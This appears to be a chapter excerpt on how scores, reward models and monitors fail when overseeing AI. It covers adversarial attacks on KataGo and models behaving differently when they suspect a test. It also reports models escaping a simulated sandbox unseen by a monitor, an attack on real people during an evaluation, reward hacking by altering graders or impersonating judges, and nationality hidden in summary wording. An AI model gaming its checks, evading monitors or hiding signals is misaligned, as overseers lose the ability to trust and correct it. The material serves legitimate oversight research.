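KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs purely to beat it. The best of these won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running at a setting stronger than the best human players. Human amateurs could beat this program, but it beat KataGo by steering games into an unusual kind of position that KataGo badly misjudges.

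KataGo's value network had learned to predict the winner from games that KataGo played against itself. In the games KataGo lost to the new opponent, the network typically estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the decisive capture. If a 99% estimate had been accurate across the 1,000 games, KataGo would have lost about 10 of them, but it lost 973.

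KataGo's estimate may still have been a good average over games like those it trained on. The opponent's estimates of who would win were less confident and changed more slowly, so someone watching both programs would at least have noticed that they disagreed. A second estimate from a differently trained program seems a more useful warning than a longer track record for the first.

Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness. Longer calculation helped somewhat, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

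An earlier opponent had beaten KataGo, which was playing without search, by tricking it into ending games too soon. The researchers themselves made the first defence by adding a rule that prevented this, and that opponent then lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they trained a new opponent against the protected program, it found the more serious weakness.

KataGo's developers then added positions of the troublesome kind to its training, using them to start 0.08% of its practice games. The opponent's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games against one later version. By the calculation for clean records, the upper limit on its win rate against that version was about 6%, but this limit applied only to the opponent as it was then trained. After Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo was now searching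 more deeply.

The defence had some effect. The retrained opponent won only 7 of 40 games (17.5%) when KataGo searched even more deeply, and beating the improved network took more computation per percentage point of win rate than beating the original. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical.

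Training on games that contained the troublesome positions partly repaired KataGo's estimates, which more ordinary games wouldn't have done, but researchers could supply those games only after an opponent had found the weakness. To see whether the weakness had an identifiable cause, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by one stone, where only one position in each pair was troublesome. The activity differed sharply in a few channels of one layer, and the developers' extra training had changed much the same channels. This is a promising clue, but it doesn't yet explain why the network misjudges these positions or show which others it misjudges.

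Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Grid operators may have less to fear from this than Go players do, because storms don't search for a controller's weak points. A saboteur would, however, and operators can infer very little about how such an attack would go from the success rate in 1,000 random blackouts.

### A half-erased whiteboard

Value estimates can also fail on unfamiliar cases without anyone trying to make them fail. The humanoid robot study compared two critics on the same recording of the robot wiping a whiteboard. One was trained at this stage on robot data alone, and the other was also trained on videos of people doing the task, including how they recovered from mistakes. The first critic gave values that were too high when the robot had erased only part of the writing. The second gave lower values at that point and tracked the robot's actual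 progress more closely.

Because the robot lost a point per step, an inflated value effectively meant that the critic overestimated how quickly or reliably the robot would finish the work. An overseer who used the value to decide when to step in might have left the robot alone for too long.

The evidence is limited. The researchers published this comparison for a single recording and reported no measure of the error. The robot's success rate at wiping the board rose from 45% to 80% over three rounds of collecting data and retraining, but several changes contributed to the rise, and the videos may account for only part of it.

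The researchers attribute the problem to how rarely the robot's own attempts included recoveries from unfinished or nearly failed states. More data fixed it in this case, but more attempts of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped much. Someone had to realise that the critic lacked examples of half-finished work, which took a modest amount of causal understanding but didn't require tracing the critic's calculations.

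### Tests that a model recognises as tests

Unlike the grid simulator, a language model may notice that someone is testing it and behave differently. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a report on this and related problems in December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. In it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In 96% of the episodes of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on their findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

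Trials in which a model suspects a test can still represent later use if the model is just as suspicious in real use, or if it behaves the same way whether or not it is suspicious. But suppose a model passed 1,000 tests without a failure, suspected a test in 96% of them, and rarely has such suspicions in real use. Only about 40 of the tests are then direct evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and 40 clean trials give an upper limit of about 7% on the failure rate, instead of the 0.3% that 1,000 would give. The developers would need 25,000 tests to get 1,000 without suspicion, and those 1,000 might be unusual in other ways, such as being very short.

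Early evidence is mixed on whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an easy way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It might also understate the effect, since the model could have suspected a test even without the added line.

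*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction. It compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent meets a warning or restriction and has to decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Results moved one way when the stated purpose was right and the other way when it was wrong.

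The two findings are compatible. The line that peralice added also gave away roughly what the benchmark measured, so Fable 5.2 may have responded to the test's purpose rather than to the fact that it was a test. If so, counting how often models suspect a test isn't enough to correct the results. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, an AI judge with access to readings of the model's internal activity concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gives little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look safer or less safe.

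A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI security evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the evaluation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning shows that it thought nothing was real. This seems right, since a model that makes such mistakes could also make them after release.

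More tests of the same kind can't repair this loss, because they raise the same suspicion. One remedy is to draw the tests from real use. TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026) describes a method OpenAI published in June 2026, which gives an unreleased model a sample of real past conversations to answer, so that it is less likely to notice it is being tested. The other remedy is to measure the suspicion's causal effect by changing it while keeping the task the same.

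Overseers can also wait until after release and count failures in real use, where the sample is representative by definition. The count is accurate only if someone notices the failures. In one AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, or restricted environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. With the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It refused to try in 64% of episodes, which are excluded from the 45% figure. If a monitor misses half of all failures, 1,000 uses without an alarm are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%, twice the limit for a monitor that catches every failure. If it consistently misses one kind of failure, even a million uses may not reveal it.

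## When the score measures the wrong thing

A reward model, like a monitor, can miss a bad answer, because it learned from raters who sometimes prefer bad answers to good ones. Its score predicts which output they would choose, so it can at most help explain why they would prefer an output, and only in Hempel's sense of showing that the preference was to be expected. Raters might prefer an answer because it is correct, because it is long or because it agrees with them, and the score does not distinguish between these reasons.

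### Two answers with one score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she can safely take two medicines together, and mentions that she thinks she can. One answer bluntly and correctly tells her not to. Another is long and warm, and wrongly agrees with her. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a toy formula that fits this case:

$$r = 0.6\,q + 0.4\,s$$

Suppose an answer's score is 0.6q + 0.4s, where q is how good the answer is, from 0 to 1, and s is how strongly it has some feature that earns reward without making it better. A correct answer with a q of 0.9 and an s of 0.2 scores 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. A flattering answer with a q of 0.4 and an s of 0.95 scores 0.24 + 0.38, which is also 0.62.

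The two towns' restart plans both had a value of 0.8, which meant the towns had the same chance of getting their power back. These two answers also have equal scores, but the scores measure only predicted appeal to raters, and one of the answers could put the user in hospital.

### Selecting for the score

A chatbot that writes sixteen answers and sends the user the highest-scoring one is using best-of-n sampling, with n equal to 16. This is the simplest way to use a reward model.

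In the toy example, the language model produces three kinds of answer. A good one (q = 0.9, s = 0.2) turns up 49% of the time and scores 0.62. A mediocre one (q = 0.6, s = 0.3) also turns up 49% of the time and scores 0.48. The remaining 2% are flattering answers with an s of 1, which score 0.64 although their quality is only 0.4. Among ordinary answers the score works well, since it ranks good above mediocre. The averages for the selected answer are:

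| Answers to choose from | Score | Real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four candidates, selection mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. With 100, the chance that at least one candidate is flattering is 87%, and a flattering candidate always wins. With 19 or more, the developers would get better answers by picking one at random, but if they watched only the score, they would see steady improvement.

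Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in real language models. Tracking true quality throughout the process would have required a huge number of human judgments, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It judged 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those judgments, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score.

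The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. They called this overoptimization. Their formulas for the gold score under best-of-n sampling and under reinforcement learning are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from what it would originally have written. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then made accurate predictions for up to 60,000.

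Random error that follows a bell curve would not by itself produce such a fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with equal variance, then each extra point of score brings half a point of real quality on average. The score would exaggerate the improvement, but choosing the higher-scoring answer would still help on average. Since the gold score fell, either the noise was of some other kind or the proxies were systematically wrong about some of the answers they scored highest.

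The gold model was a stand-in for people, so the experiment doesn't show where the peak would be for human raters. Larger proxies and more training data improved the results, which suggests developers can push the peak further away. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

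But the fall is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score is wrong about every answer but still ranks them all perfectly. Errors do damage when they favour the kinds of answer that optimisation can reach. An overseer therefore needs to know how hard someone has selected for a score, as well as how accurate the score was before that selection.

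### Biases in current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the leader of a public ranking. In one test, they used only questions on which a model scored the right answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

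All five also preferred a confident wrong answer to the same wrong answer with an admission of uncertainty. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. An older model rewarded padding, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that exclamation marks and bold text can also affect a score.

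Some of these biases are fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished hedged from direct answers, and removing it reduced the bias with almost no loss of general accuracy. The same approach didn't work for flattery, because reducing a model's agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced its agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks.

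Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model while subtracting points for length. The language model's average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as they intended. But its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy did not change when the model was trained without the length penalty, so the penalty caused the drop. A plausible reason is that hedging adds length, and reward models already give it lower scores.

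They also proved that when developers edit a reward model to remove a bias and check it on a fixed set of answers, they cannot in general determine from any measurement on that set whether they removed the bias, moved it to another feature or overcorrected. This holds even if they know the true quality of every answer, because the damage appears in the answers that a language model learns to write under the edited reward. Developers can distinguish these outcomes if they also examine those new answers and track features other than the one they targeted. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published attempts to fix such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had worked.

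### Agents that exploit their graders

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. Flattery is a mild form. An AI agent that writes and runs code is capable of more serious forms, such as altering the program that scores its work.

Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, treated unusually high scores as a reason to suspect that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated, and read the runs that earned them. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), this led them to three groups of tasks where they read every run and found many more attempts to cheat, a lot of which had failed.

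*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (May 2026) reported that every frontier model it tested exploited flaws in its instructions or grading, and that training models to reason by reinforcement learning substantially raised the rate of such exploits. The tendency may also be quite general. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers gave models different beliefs about what a grader rewards and measured how much their behaviour changed. Training a model on reward hacks made its behaviour depend more on these beliefs, even though the documents that instilled them never mentioned the hacks it had learned.

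Obvious cheating seems to have become rarer in more recent tests, though a weak score remains easy to exploit. *OWE-Bench* (2026), which tests models on long engineering tasks, found attempts to cheat in only 38 of 2,912 trials by fourteen models, and no successful exploit changed a model's rank. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. peralice found the same on tasks built to tempt models, where Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next-best model about 30%. But on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 still exploited the flaws.

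### An overseer who knows less than the system

Even careful graders can reward the wrong thing if the system has information they lack. Christiano called the task of preventing this the informed oversight problem. To reward actions that are good and don't just look good, graders need all the information the system has about how good its action is.

One of his examples is an AI system that defends a computer network. Its owner rewards it whenever she sees no sign of an attack. The system could earn that reward by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever would reveal them. She could watch every bit that crosses the network and still not recognise an attack that the system understands.

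An overseer may misjudge a system's work even if it is more intelligent than the system. If a system copies an obscure painting and presents it as original, the system may know what it copied, while a far cleverer critic would have to search through all the paintings in the world to find the source. *Informed oversight*, an entry on Arbital, a wiki that covered AI alignment, states the condition formally. Let U(y) be how good action y really is and B(y) the reward the overseer gives. The system has an incentive to do its best only if B(y) is a good estimate of U(y) by the system's own standards, so that it can't predict where the overseer will be wrong, as it can in the painting example.

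The overseer can't safely rely on the system's record either, as people might with the accelerator design, because the record shows only which actions looked good to her.

The Alignment Research Center sees how to train a model to make the world good, rather than just make the user think it is good, as an unsolved technical problem. A member of the group suspects that its tools, if they worked, could train a model to do either, but the group has not yet worked out how to aim for making the world good.

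### Paying for explanations

An obvious remedy is to reward the system for explaining itself. Christiano suggested adding the overseer's evaluation of an action to a measure of how informative the system's explanation of that action is. Saunders analyses the problem with this in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*. Some made-up numbers make the problem clearer.

An honest action earns 6 points, and a good explanation of any action earns 3 more, so the system can get 9 by acting honestly and explaining why. A deceptive action looks better to the overseer and earns 10 if the system doesn't explain it. With a full explanation, it earns 2 plus the 3 for explaining, for a total of 5. The system therefore scores highest by deceiving the overseer and explaining nothing. If the bonus for explanations were much larger, the system would instead have an incentive to choose actions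 that are easy to explain well over actions that are good.

Saunders proposes that the overseer evaluate each action before she reads its explanation, using everything she has learned from earlier ones, and reward only information that is new to her. The first time the system tries the deceptive action, it should explain it, because it gets 10 + 3 = 13. From then on, the overseer recognises the trick and gives the deceptive action 2. The honest action still gets 6, so the system switches to that. Each action is a separate training episode, so the system gains nothing by keeping quiet now to protect a future reward.

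Saunders lists three ways in which this could break down:

1. The system earns the reward for each kind of explanation only once, so it has few chances to learn how to give one.
2. The system may learn to carry out a deception before it learns to explain it. In the meantime, nobody can detect that anything is wrong.
3. Some deceptions may have no explanation that helps the overseer recognise the next one. Learning that a painting copies one particular original doesn't reveal copies of other paintings.

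The overseer also suffers the full harm of each new deception the first time the system uses it. That could be acceptable when the restarts are simulated, but hardly in a real blackout. And someone has to measure how informative an explanation is, which gives the system another score to exploit.

### Scores by criterion and written critiques

Developers can replace a single score with separate scores for criteria such as accuracy, clarity and tone, much as reward decomposition splits an agent's expected return. This would distinguish the two answers about medicines that both scored 0.62, because one would get 0.9 for quality and 0.2 for appeal, and the other 0.4 and 0.95. An overseer could see that the flattering answer's score came from its tone and decide to give tone less weight.

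But the overseer would see the 0.4 only if the accuracy score measured accuracy. In practice, it predicts whether a judge would call the answer accurate, so if the judges know little about drug interactions, a confident wrong answer could easily get 0.9 for accuracy as well. Separate scores help to explain why one answer beat another, provided the system uses them to choose, but these more detailed scores still don't give a reason to believe the answer. Lamparth and colleagues' proof applies to rubric scores too.

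Some reward models write a critique of an answer before scoring it, and the critique can supply a real reason. If the objection is that both medicines thin the blood, a pharmacist can check that, and if it is true, the user shouldn't take them together. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* argues that AI progress makes the tasks harder without improving people's ability to evaluate them, which is the case for giving people such help.

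A reward model's critique of an answer may be valid without explaining the answer's score, because the model might have given the same score whatever critique it wrote. Developers can test this by reversing the critique and checking whether the score changes.

AI judges can also be fooled. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that models trained against AI judges have learned to cheat too subtly for the judge to notice, and even to impersonate the judge. Penalising detected cheating can make this worse by teaching a model to cheat in other ways. The researchers instead directed what a model learned from detected cheating into a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. In small models, this also prevented some cheating that the judge had missed.

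### Approving steps in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, changed what the system gets rewarded for. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows, so a system can learn a long plan that nobody understands if the plan ends in a high reward. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits each action only with

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

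where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. She makes this estimate without seeing how things turn out. The system can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that look sensible to her beforehand.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three experiments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and bad code that passed them. With MONA, it got a lower measured reward but wrote code that did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

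In the second, a model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in its wording. For example, it described the same finances more gloomily when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost none. But when the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the decisions changed, so nationality was a cause. When the model was trained with MONA instead, its decisions didn't depend on nationality.

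The third was a simple grid game where an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole in view of a camera. Agents that planned far ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block and collect the reward twice, but the MONA agent did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this contrast and began testing approval from a learned model instead of a person.

In a further experiment on the loan task, the researchers replaced the judge's approval with the result of a rollout, in which a frozen model read the summary and made the decision. The cheating came back, as the system learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary and the frozen model responded to it. If rollouts supply the reward, training can find whatever raises their success rate, including things the overseer would have forbidden.

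MONA has drawbacks. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because nobody would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think monitoring is enough. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and a chatbot could still flatter. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge, which could severely limit very capable systems.

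The approval is still a number, and an operator who saw only r^A would learn no more from it than from 0.90. But MONA does make the overseer's reasons matter. If the grid operators approve a switching step because it isolates a damaged line, the system learns partly from their understanding of the grid, instead of from a result that may have had another cause. Their reason would be worth recording beside the number, though it could be mistaken.

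### Reasons written to please

A system can learn to produce convincing reasons just as it learns to produce high scores. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a flawed reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the model's reward rose while its accuracy on test cases fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, 141 of 320 answers had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. Its answers had also become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. A reader without legal training would probably have found them more persuasive.

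*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a similar case from 2026. A prompt change led a system to imitate the expected wording, which raised its "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0% but made it no more precise at finding defects. Asking for reasons can even make the problem worse. Farquhar and colleagues would let an agent argue for its action before the overseer approves it, but they warn that this can make single-step cheating more likely.

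An explanation can also mislead even when it is open about what a model did. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on tasks with tempting shortcuts. The models wrote out an explicit rationale in 72% of the episodes in which they cheated, often presenting the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). An overseer who read such a rationale would know what the model did and might well agree that it was fine.

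Written reasons are still useful because they contain claims that someone may be able to check, which a bare score usually doesn't. When peralice first skimmed the attempts by Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanation was so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. But the numbers the model claimed to use were slightly different from the ones in its code, and the difference was large enough to change what the solution did. With only a score, there would have been nothing to compare with the code. However, if the overseer had been unable to read the code, the explanation would have made her more confident in a false answer.
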